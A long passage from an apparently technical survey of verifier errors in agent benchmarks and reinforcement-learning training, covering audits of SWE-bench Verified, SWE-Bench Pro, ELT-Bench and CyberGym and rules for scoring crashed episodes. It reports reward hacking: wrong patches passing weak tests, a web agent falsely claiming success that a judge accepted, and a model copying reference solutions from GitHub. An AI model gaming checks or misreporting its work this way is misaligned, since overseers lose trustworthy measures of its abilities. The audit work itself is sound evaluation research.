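Now suppose that 900 of the 1,000 runs fail. The same 10.7% would mean 96 wrong fails beside only 100 correct passes, so the false-negative rate would be 49%. The general formula is

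false-negative rate = (fails × share of fails that are wrong) ÷ (fails × share of fails that are wrong + passes × share of passes that are right)

Only the false negatives belong in this calculation. Episodes from broken tasks should be removed before counting, because a broken task has no fair verdict to compare with the verifier's.

The example's results depend heavily on the assumption that every pass is right. Dong and colleagues sampled no passes, so we can't use their data to check it. If a fifth of the 600 passes were wrong, the false-negative rate would rise only to 8.2%. But the verifier would have passed 120 of the 477 runs that did not do the task, a false-positive rate of 25%, and J would fall from 0.93 to 0.67.

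For the web benchmarks, better data exist. Dong and colleagues drew their web episodes from a collection by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, where experts had labelled 1,302 episodes regardless of the official verdict. On WebArena, averaging over four agents, the experts counted 38% of episodes as successes, while the official checks passed 26%. According to *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which breaks the results down by benchmark, 79.0% of WebArena's passes were right, and the checks recognised 53.8% of the real successes. For every 1,000 episodes, that works out as follows:

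| | Verdict: pass | Verdict: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Did the task (383)** | 206 | 177 |
| **Did not do the task (617)** | 55 | 562 |

Here 177 of 739 fail verdicts are wrong, or 24%, close to the 22% that Dong and colleagues found in their small WebArena sample. But the false-negative rate, the share of successful runs that the verifier marked as fails, is 177/383, or 46%. Using the 24% as the false-negative rate would understate it by about half. With a false-positive rate of 9%, J is 0.45.

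AssistantBench is a more extreme case. Dong and colleagues found no false negatives among its 23 fails, but by the experts' labels its check recognised only 12.5% of real successes. Both can be true if agents hardly ever succeed, because few fails will then be wrong even if the check misses most successes.

### Which way different verifiers err

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used matchers on mathematics problems from four training sets. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, having found that its labels agreed almost completely with people's on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were right, but the matchers accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. On general science questions, one matcher accepted just 47% of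 right answers.

How often a verifier is wrong depends largely on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Xin in which four configurations of common matchers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference.

With agents, a matcher also has to find the answer in a long record. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, ran a data-analysis agent on 153 tasks with numerical answers, and a reviewer found 72 of its answers correct. A program that took the last number in the output recognised 19 of the 72. A program that looked near keywords from the question recognised 62, and a language model that read the whole output recognised 70. The false-negative rate for the same agent on the same tasks was therefore 74%, 14% or 3%, depending on the matcher.

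None of the three accepted any of the 81 wrong answers, but the 95% upper limit on each one's false-positive rate is still about 3.7%. This comes from the "rule of three", which gives a limit of about 3/n when n cases produce no errors. Showing that a rate is below 1% would take about 300 cases without an error. Zheng and Hsu also had only one reviewer, who could see the automatic grades while sorting the excerpts.

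Unit tests can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. Developers usually write a project's tests to accompany one fix, so the tests may miss a broken alternative or require a detail that the agent had no way of knowing. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhang of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the solutions that a longer set of tests rejected. When Zhang inspected such cases, only about half of the solutions were wrong. In the other half, the longer tests were at fault. In a study by Rajan, tests that a language model wrote to close loopholes were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected even the reference solution.

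Model judges often pass failed attempts. Lù and colleagues tested 12 of them on their web episodes, and none reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of each judge's passes were wrong. The judges tended to accept the agent's own account. In one task, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one from the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim.

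The table compares several verifiers on the same material. The mathematics figures come from a study by Cai and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise. Rosset and colleagues tested two published model judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, each with its original model and again with GPT-5.2.

| Verifier | Material | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | MATH-500, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
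| Model judge | MATH-500, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 140 web episodes | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 140 web episodes | 10% | 44% | 0.46 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 140 web episodes | 22% | 33% | 0.45 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 140 web episodes | 7% | 57% | 0.36 |
| Rosset and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.2 | 140 web episodes | 1% | 32% | 0.67 |

The common advice that rules reject too much and judges accept too much has many exceptions. WebVoyager's lenient judge became strict when it was run on a newer model with the same instructions. The newer model made WebJudge worse overall, because the extra false negatives outweighed the false positives it avoided. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong mathematics answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Rules can also accept too much. Xin found a matcher that accepted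 answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, presumably because the difference fell within its rounding tolerance.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. That seems right, and it means that published error rates are a poor substitute for auditing one's own verifier. Published rates are also hard to compare because studies count uncertain verdicts differently. Sun and colleagues' verifier had a false-positive rate of only 5.4% on scientific software, but it reached a decision in just 70% of episodes. When they counted the undecided episodes as failures, the verifier missed 40% of the real successes.

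Verifiers tend to look more accurate in audits on constructed cases than in audits on real episodes. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a test of 1,200 submissions whose correct verdicts were known beforehand. The verifier wrongly accepted 3 of the 800 incorrect submissions and wrongly rejected 6 of the 400 correct ones. All six rejected files described the right three-dimensional surface with a different mesh. These error rates are very low, but constructed cases miss the same kinds of errors as handwritten trial submissions.

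### Why an audit goes out of date

As training changes how often the agent succeeds, an audit will find different shares of passes and fails to be wrong, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. The imaginary verifier from the beginning has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. When the agent succeeds in 5% of its episodes, 70% of the passes and about 1% of the fails are wrong. When it succeeds in 60%, 8% of the passes and 25% of the fails are wrong. Someone who tracked only the share of wrong fails would think the verifier was getting worse. Converting the shares into false-positive and false-negative rates avoids that mistake.

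A verifier's error rates can also change. Huang and colleagues found that answer matchers recognised a smaller share of right answers as the model giving them got stronger. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are longer and more varied in form, and rules handle such answers badly. The false negatives are therefore concentrated among answers that show the new abilities training is supposed to reinforce. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for a model judge that works without reference answers. It rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

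A stronger agent's failures are also harder to recognise because they look more like successes. In the same study, by Zhou and colleagues, the judge caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%.

Rosset and colleagues' results for web agents support the same conclusion, though less clearly than they first appear to. They compared the official verifiers of three benchmarks with their own judge on episodes by Fara-7B, a small agent, and by GPT-5. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the official verifier's false-positive rate was 23% for Fara-7B and 49% for GPT-5. But these rates treat the judge's verdicts as correct, and the judge makes mistakes. On Fara-7B's Online-Mind2Web episodes, it failed 31% of real successes and passed 8% of real failures. If those rates also held for GPT-5, about 40%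 of the GPT-5 episodes it failed would really be successes, compared with 5% for Fara-7B. The official verifier would be right to pass those episodes, but its passes would be counted as false positives, which could explain much of the apparent rise. A rough correction still leaves an increase, from about 20% to 30%.

All of these comparisons use different models rather than one agent at different points in its training. Direct evidence from training is limited and mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a weak model judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. In Zhang's study of the leaky MBPP tests, false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps.

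Nobody can predict which of these patterns a training run will follow, so the audit has to use the current agent's own episodes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training. For a long run that leaves a large gap, so a smaller audit is worth doing whenever the pass rate jumps. A jump can mean either that the agent has learned the task or that it has found a weakness in the verifier. It helps to mix a few episodes from the previous audit into each new batch without telling the reviewers. If their labels for the old episodes have changed, some of the apparent drift comes from the reviewers.

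## What audits of agent benchmarks have found

Northcutt and colleagues (2021) reported that mislabelled examples were pervasive even in the test sets of standard machine-learning benchmarks. Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) found that the examples a model struggles to learn are often mislabelled. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and reports the same pattern in coding tasks.

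In those older test sets, the label was usually a single stored answer. An agent benchmark stores a verifier instead, and a faulty verifier may give the wrong verdict on one attempt at a task and the right verdict on the next. The share of faulty tasks can therefore differ a lot from the share of wrong verdicts. Auditors have measured both, and it isn't always clear which one a headline figure refers to.

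### The hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bugs that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and its patch must pass hidden tests written for the real fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tests were too specific, some bug reports were too vague, and some environments made tests fail whatever the agent did. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

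OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February. It covered 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

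The reviewers flagged 82 of the 138 tasks they re-examined, or 59.4%. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so this rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the reviewers were right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, since nobody re-examined the other 362.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One task is to add support for Python's type hints to the code checker pylint. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working patch without a function of that name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the task description didn't cover. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

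An audit of tasks that a model often fails will mostly find tests that are too strict. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for tests that are too weak. In 28.5% of 49 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an incorrect patch passed the tests. Rajan constructed these patches to pass the tests, so the figure measures how many tasks allow a false positive rather than how often agents get one. But agents also seem to benefit from weak tests. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on the weakly tested tasks than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult.

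Most of these wrong patches have more than minor errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that strengthens benchmark tests, classified 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed its own. The basic logic was wrong in 46%, and another 29% fixed the main case but missed related ones. The rest mixed up data types or failed at boundary values.

### Two counts of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with larger coding tasks and written requirements added to each. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit.

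An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and earlier attempts by models. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's headline estimate is about 30%.

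Both reviews sorted faults into the same four types: tests that are too strict, instructions that omit something the tests require, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, and instructions that mislead the agent.

Most of the gap between the agents' count of 200 and the engineers' 249 seems to come from tests that cover too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents in about 30 (4.1%). If each broken task is counted once, under its main fault, the two reviews' totals for all other faults differ by about ten tasks.

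The reviewers also worked from different evidence. The agents could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a question that the instructions leave open. The engineers first judged the tasks from the instructions, the tests and the reference patch, so they may have counted some gaps that the rest of the project would have filled. The results also depend on the threshold for "broken". "Not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, yet they counted only 249 as broken. Presumably some rule about severity or agreement excluded the other 37, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

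Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed over, so both counts could be too low.

### How agents pass flawed tasks

OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit's reviews found 170 to 180 tasks that were too strict, vague or misleading, nearly a quarter of the benchmark, not counting tasks whose main fault was weak tests. If no model could pass any of these flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be about 77%. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, including at least 26 to 36 of these flawed tasks.

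An agent can sometimes pass a flawed task by happening to do what the tests require. If a hidden test requires a certain function name, an agent that follows the project's naming habits may choose it. If the instructions have two reasonable readings, some attempts will follow the one that the tests accept.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision by the benchmark's maintainers, reports results for 27 tasks whose instructions the maintainers repaired. Before the repair, every agent configuration had failed 18 of these tasks, and at least one had passed each of the other nine. After the repair, all the frontier systems solved 15 of the 18.

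An agent may also learn the hidden requirement from outside the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task never clearly asks for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An agent with network access can look up the answer. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had "solved". When they blocked the site, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks.

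This may be worse for training than an impossible task, which teaches the agent nothing. If only the attempts that guess or remember the hidden detail pass, training reinforces guessing and remembering.

### What the maintainers had to repair

Dan and colleagues edited 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They counted each task once, under the fault its main edit addressed.

| Fault | Edited | Discarded | Usual effect | Example |
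|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | 119 | 22 | Correct solutions fail | The test expects an app to appear as "Sample", but an agent following the instructions reports "Sample.app" |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct solutions fail | The instructions specify one type of input and the test supplies another |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 | Wrong solutions pass | A cache that never stores or returns anything passes, because the tests cover only its error handling |
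| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | The task is easier than intended | The instructions name the block of code to change |
| Verifier or environment fault | 228 | 19 | Correct solutions fail | A library is missing, so a test doesn't run, and the verifier counts that as a failure |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | | Rewording that fixes no fault |

In total, they edited or discarded 66% of the tasks, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of 30%. Much of the difference comes from how tasks were counted. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often so that the verifier would run the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. That removes a source of false failures, but some of those tasks may not have produced any. Excluding the last two rows of the table leaves 212 tasks, or 29%. This is close to OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI had no category for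 instructions that give away the solution.

The repair work also shows that an audit's findings depend on where the auditors look. In the last round of checks, one agent compared the instructions with the tests and the reference patch, and a person reviewed its flags. This flagged 161 tasks. A second check, of failed runs by strong agents, flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first check had not flagged. Some contradictions are hard to see until an agent writes a sensible solution and the tests reject it.

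Engineers reviewed all 200 flagged tasks and left 43 of them unchanged. They corrected faulty instructions but never altered a test to match an instruction, and they discarded most tasks with faulty tests. A second engineer who hadn't seen the original task wrote a solution from the corrected instruction alone, and the correction was kept only if that solution passed. The best system scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks.

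Repaired tasks can break again. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), on maintaining the Terminal-Bench benchmark, lists "task drift" as a separate type of fault, in which a working task breaks because a package, website or public interface changes after release. In pilot runs, the audit alone didn't detect drift reliably, so the maintainers added another stage to the process.

### Did a third of verdicts come out wrong?

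In May 2026, two months before OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the startup Datacurve audited the same benchmark by counting wrong verdicts rather than broken tasks. It drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, for about 900 episodes. A model judge then decided whether each patch actually solved the task.

According to VentureBeat, the benchmark's verifiers "accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, and about a third of all verdicts were wrong. These figures can't all be right as worded. If 8.5% is the false-positive rate and 24% the false-negative rate, the overall error rate is a weighted average of the two and must lie between them.

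The two figures, 8.5% for wrong passes and 24% for wrong fails, add up to roughly a third. Adding them makes sense only if both are shares of all episodes, which is the likelier reading because it makes the three figures consistent. In its own announcement, Datacurve gives slightly different numbers, "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", and doesn't say what they are percentages of.

The choice has a large effect on J, which measures how well a verifier separates success from failure. If the figures are error rates, J is 0.68. If they are shares of all episodes, J depends on how many episodes passed. If half passed, 65.5% of episodes were real successes (the 50% that passed, minus the 8.5% wrongly passed, plus the 24% wrongly failed). The false-negative rate would then be 24/65.5, or 37%, the false-positive rate would be 8.5/34.5, or 25%, and J would be 0.39.

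The result also calls for caution because no person checked the model judge's verdicts, and model judges can be very lenient with code. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares the verdicts of three model judges with the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests, on patches from 35 agents. For the median agent, the judges accepted between 40% and 66% of the patches that had failed the tests. Some of those patches were probably correct, because many of the tests are too strict. But a judge that accepted wrong patches this readily would also report many correct fails as wrong.

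The 900 episodes also cover only 30 tasks. If wrong verdicts clustered by task as strongly as in Xin's mathematics analysis, the 900 episodes would provide about as much information as 55 independent ones.

Datacurve also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the audit to launch DeepSWE, a rival benchmark with 113 tasks. By the same method, DeepSWE's verifiers wrongly passed 0.3% and wrongly failed 1.1%. A few days later, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran all 113 reference solutions through their own verifiers, and four failed. It remained unclear whether the tasks were broken, the tests unstable or the environments out of date. Datacurve's audit could have missed all four, because a random sample of 30 tasks has a 29% chance of including none of them.

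All 113 reference solutions failed in Kim's first run because a Docker component was missing from Kim's machine, so every task stopped before it reached the verifier. Kim had suspected a setup problem because 113 tasks were unlikely to be broken independently.

In June, Datacurve released *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which fixes outdated dependencies, removes unstable tests and grades each solution in a clean environment. Pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version.

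### Three error rates from one audit of ELT-Bench

ELT-Bench tests whether agents can build data pipelines. The agent loads data from several sources into a warehouse, then writes database queries that turn it into specified tables. The verifier compares each column with a reference, and a table passes only if all its columns match. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 100 tasks. In 81 of them, it produced the tables but at least one column didn't match, for a total of 660 mismatched columns.

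For each mismatched column, a model worked out what query would have reproduced the reference, and a data engineer reviewed its report. They attributed 218 of the 660 mismatches (33.0%) to the benchmark. In 156 of those, the comparison was too rigid. For example, the agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441, while the reference gave it as 4.41, in per cent. Another 32 columns had ambiguous descriptions, such as matches won "in the 2010 season" of a sport whose seasons run across two calendar years. The last 30 had reference values that no reasonable query could produce. In one of them, the "most influential user" of a website meant anyone with a reputation score of exactly 995, although other users had scores above 87,000.

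The result looks far worse when counted by task, because one bad column is enough to mark a task as faulty. Of the 81 failed tasks, 67 (82.7%) had at least one benchmark error, but 55 of those also had agent errors and would have failed anyway. Only 12 tasks, or 15% of the 81, failed solely because of benchmark errors.

For training, the relevant rate is 15% if the agent gets a single reward for the whole task and 33% if it gets a reward for each column.

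This also explains why the corrections changed the score only moderately. The agent had passed 46 of the 203 tables, or 22.7%. A more flexible comparison alone raised this to 61, removing the 30 bad columns alone raised it to 50, and doing both raised it to 66, or 32.5%. A second agent also reached 66, up from 41, which closed the gap between the two. Zanoli and colleagues left the ambiguous descriptions unchanged, arguing that agents should be able to deal with them, a choice that is easier to defend in a benchmark than in training.

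The 33% may well be too low. To check the new comparison, three engineers judged a sample of columns without knowing whether either version of the verifier had passed them. They agreed with all 20 of the sampled corrections. But of 15 columns that both versions had rejected, they judged 7 equivalent to the reference. The audit had attributed nearly all such failures to the agent. The sample of 15 is tiny, but it suggests that many correct columns still fail.

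The auditors also could not always determine the right answer. The model had proposed replacements for the impossible reference values in the 30 columns. Three engineers then wrote their own queries from the task description, and each pair agreed on only 58% of the columns on average. Where at least two agreed, their answer matched the model's in only 42% of cases. Zanoli and colleagues therefore removed the columns instead of using the model's replacements.

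### CyberGym: right passes on faulty tasks

In CyberGym, an agent reads a description of a security flaw and writes an input that triggers it. The verifier runs the input on two versions of the program, from before and after the flaw was fixed, and the agent passes if only the older version crashes. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks and, separately, the inputs one agent had submitted.

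Auditors found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%). In 178 of these, the "fixed" version still contained part of the flaw, so a correct input could crash both versions and be marked as a failure. In 110, the description and the fix concerned a different flaw from the one in the original crash report.

Ding and Wu also checked their own labels. A model had assessed each task twice, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the two assessments differed. Two reviewers re-examined a sample of 90 of the other 1,400 tasks without seeing the labels, and overturned 2 labels, both of which had wrongly marked a task as faulty. Weighted to reflect the whole set, that is about 12 wrong labels in 1,400. The reviewers found no faults in the 40 sampled tasks labelled clean, but with so small a sample, the true share of faulty tasks could still be as high as 7.5%, which would mean up to 85 undetected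 faulty tasks.

The second part of the audit asked whether each input that passed had triggered the intended flaw. In one case, an agent had to reproduce a flaw in how a font library reads one kind of table. Its input crashed a different part of the library and passed only because the newer version happened to include a fix for that flaw as well. Set against the task labels, the results were:

| | Pass, intended flaw | Pass, other flaw | Pass, unclear | Fail | Total |
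|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No fault found in the task** | 1,009 | 39 | 4 | 117 | 1,169 |
| **Fault found in the task** | 178 | 50 | 6 | 104 | 338 |
| **All tasks** | 1,187 | 89 | 10 | 221 | 1,507 |

The agent's score falls from 85.3% to 78.8% if only passes on the intended flaw count. More than half of the faulty tasks still produced a correct pass, and 39 of the 89 incorrect passes came from tasks with no known fault. Discarding every faulty task would therefore remove 178 correct passes and leave those 39 incorrect ones.

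The table's columns are less certain than its rows. For most passes, a program compared the crash report with the original one, and a model judged the rest. Nobody has independently checked those verdicts. Ding and Wu also count an input as wrong if it triggers a different flaw that fits the description. That is fair if the task is to reproduce one particular flaw, but the agent saw only the description and could not tell which flaw was meant.

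### What carries over to training

Training tasks are more likely to share the types of fault found in these audits than the rates. Many collections of training tasks are built like SWE-bench, from real fixes and their tests, so they are likely to have the same hidden function names and incomplete bug descriptions. Training tasks also get less scrutiny. Developers typically accept a task once the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them, without trying a different correct fix.

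Zhang and colleagues audited one such collection, SWE-Gym. Two models examined every relevant check in the tests. When either suspected that a check was too strict, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description, and the check counted as too strict only if the tests rejected that fix. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had tests that rejected a correct fix. This figure is not directly comparable to the 16% for SWE-bench Verified, because one rejected alternative was enough for a SWE-Gym task to count, whereas OpenAI counted tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The labels are also imperfect. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without seeing the verdicts, and both judged the check unfair in only 33 cases.

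An audit of tasks also doesn't show which faults will influence the agent, because that depends on the agent's behavior. Zhang and colleagues studied this using a model with 9 billion parameters and a training set of 512 tasks. Tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. But the never-solved tasks produced almost no groups of attempts with both passes and fails, so they had little effect on training beyond wasting computing time. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved accounted for a fifth of all the groups it learned from.

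Many developers drop tasks that their model never solves. This saves computing time, but it removes the faulty tasks that harm the agent least and keeps the faulty ones it learns from. In the same study, models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two coding benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Dropping never-solved tasks did not produce this gain.

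Even a careful audit of tasks can leave many false positives. On the tasks that Zhang and colleagues kept after their audit, at least 26% of the distinct passing patches were wrong, and about half of the tasks with any passing patch had at least one wrong one. Finding such errors requires someone to examine what the agent submitted.

A good place to start is a group with both passing and failing patches. If a failed patch does everything the task asks, comparing it with one that passed will often reveal the unstated detail that the agent is about to learn.

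## Scoring an episode whose outcome cannot be settled

Repairing tasks and verifiers leaves fewer unclear outcomes, but a long training run will still produce some. For example, a sandbox may crash halfway through an episode, or the connection may drop before the final state is saved. A human reviewer could leave the verdict blank, but the training program needs either a reward or an instruction to exclude the episode.

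If re-grading can't settle the outcome, whoever runs the training can count the episode as a fail, count it as a pass, give it partial credit, rerun it or void it. Because each episode's reward is relative to the others in its group, the choice also changes what the agent learns from those other episodes.

### One group with two crashes

Suppose that in a group of eight episodes, two passed, four failed and two crashed before the verifier could run. The table shows each episode's advantage under different treatments of the crashes.

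| Treatment of the crashes | Each pass | Each fail | Each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as fails (reward 0) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Count as passes (reward 1) | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Half credit (reward 0.5) | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| Void, removed before averaging | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Void, removed after averaging | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

If the crashes count as failures, training penalises whatever the agent did in those two episodes. The two zeros also lower the group's mean reward from 0.33 to 0.25, which distorts the advantages of the other six episodes just as a false negative would.

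To void the crashes properly, the trainer removes them before calculating the mean and standard deviation. The remaining six episodes have a mean of 0.333 and a standard deviation of 0.471, so a pass gets (1 − 0.333) ÷ 0.471 = +1.41 and a fail gets −0.71.

A trainer could instead calculate all eight advantages with the crashes scored as 0, then set the crashed episodes' advantages to zero. This stops training from penalising the crashed episodes directly, but the other six episodes keep advantages calculated from group statistics that count the crashes as fails. Advantages in a group normally add up to zero, but here they add up to +1.15, so the update favours whatever the agent did in the episodes that didn't crash, even if the crashes were pure chance.

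### Fails, passes, partial credit and reruns

Each way of scoring the crashed episodes assumes something about how often they would have succeeded. Counting them as failures assumes they never would have, counting them as passes assumes they always would have, and giving half credit assumes they would have half the time. Voiding them before averaging roughly assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest of the group, here one time in three. That is reasonable if the crashes were unrelated to what the agent did.

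Giving each crashed episode the group's mean reward inflates the other episodes' advantages, as Yang and colleagues explain. The mean stays correct, but the extra values at the mean shrink the standard deviation, in this group from 0.47 to 0.41. The other advantages then grow in magnitude to +1.63 and −0.82.

A fail is the right score when the agent caused the problem or was responsible for the missing evidence, for example by not saving a required file. If the server caused the problem, a fail teaches the agent to avoid whatever exposes it to server faults. A coding agent that runs a project's whole test suite before finishing uses more time and memory than one that doesn't, so its episodes would crash more often on an unreliable server. Scoring those crashes as fails would teach it to skip the tests.

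Scoring an episode as a pass when its outcome cannot be settled is almost never right, because an agent could then earn the full reward by destroying the evidence. Accepting both readings of an ambiguous task is different because it changes the success condition and doesn't require guessing at missing facts.

Partial credit usually rewards progress in an episode that is known to have failed. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes giving failed coding episodes some reward for finding the relevant files and for passing some of the tests, so that the agent can learn from tasks it hasn't solved yet. When Pu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed instead of requiring all of them, their agent's score fell from 79.5% to 77.7%. They consider that difference only suggestive because they trained each version only once. Yang and colleagues give partial credit for GPU programs but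 not for hardware designs, because a design that compiles isn't necessarily any closer to behaving correctly.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give even a tiny amount of partial credit a large effect. If seven episodes get 0 and one gets 0.1 for opening the right file, that episode's advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to pass fully. *ScienceIDE* (2026), on training agents in scientific software projects, describes leaving out the division to avoid giving isolated successes such large advantages.

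The same thing happens with small penalties. In their coding experiments, Pu and colleagues gave 0 to wrong patches and −0.2 to episodes that produced nothing to test because of a crash, a timeout, or a patch that was missing or couldn't be applied. If a group had no successes and three wrong patches for every episode with nothing to test, each wrong patch would get an advantage of +0.58, and training would reinforce it.

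Partial credit for an unsettled episode makes sense only if the surviving evidence shows real progress. For example, a saved database might show that the agent had made two of the three requested changes before a crash.

A rerun replaces the guess with a real outcome, but it takes another episode. It should start from a clean environment and use the same version of the agent as the rest of the group. Only faults that the agent didn't cause should trigger a rerun. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage that agents do, describes an evaluation program that reran whole episodes up to five times after any error and kept the last attempt. Suppose an agent passes 30 of 100 episodes, fails 50 and crashes its own sandbox in the other 20. Rerunning every crash until an attempt finishes would raise the measured success rate from 30% to 37.5%, although the agent is no better.

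Random faults can also distort the results, because longer episodes are more likely to hit one. If every step has a 0.5% chance of a fault, a 10-step episode has a 5% chance of being lost and a 100-step episode has a 39% chance. If successes take more steps than failures, voiding the affected episodes removes a larger share of successes than of failures.

*Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how circumstances affect the behaviour of language models, describes a check for this kind of bias. About 6% of the samples failed to complete, and another 1% completed only after an automatic retry. More than 95% of the recorded errors came from outside infrastructure, and they clustered in short periods when every new run failed. The team therefore concluded that most of them occurred before the model had produced any output. Episodes that fail that early are the safest to rerun or void, because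 the agent could not have influenced the fault.

### Charging a fault to the agent or the server

Pu and colleagues give a detailed rule for separating these cases in their training protocol, CANOPY. Their agent writes and runs its own Python code in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, so it can cause almost any failure that the server can.

| Charged to the agent, scored 0 | Charged to the server, voided |
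|---|---|
| An infinite loop or a bad pattern of calls runs into a limit | A server process crashes or stops responding |
| The episode uses up its own memory allowance | The process runs out of memory because of another episode |
| The agent's requests corrupt only its own episode's state | Corruption spreads from one episode to another |

Requests that fail in the infrastructure are also counted as server failures. The trainer removes voided episodes before calculating the group statistics, so the group shrinks.

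Before this system existed, similar runs stalled at around 47% of tasks. Comparable training recipes reached 73% to 74% after the server was stabilised. This difference is larger than the effect of any change Pu and colleagues made to the training recipe in their experiments, the most harmful of which lowered the score by 17.4 points. But the stabilised server also had memory limits, automatic repair of faulty processes and better isolation between episodes, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of fewer false negatives from that of losing fewer episodes.

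They also admit that they didn't log how many episodes they voided, so they can't report an exclusion rate. They say that retraining the agent with every voided episode scored as a fail would put an upper limit on the effect of choosing which episodes to exclude, but they didn't do this.

Pu and colleagues' rule depends on the server to identify the cause of a fault, and the server can be wrong. If it attributes an agent-caused crash to a server fault, the trainer removes a real failure and the group looks better than it was. If it attributes a server fault to the agent, the episode becomes a false negative. Pu and colleagues know of no exact solution when an agent runs arbitrary code inside the environment.

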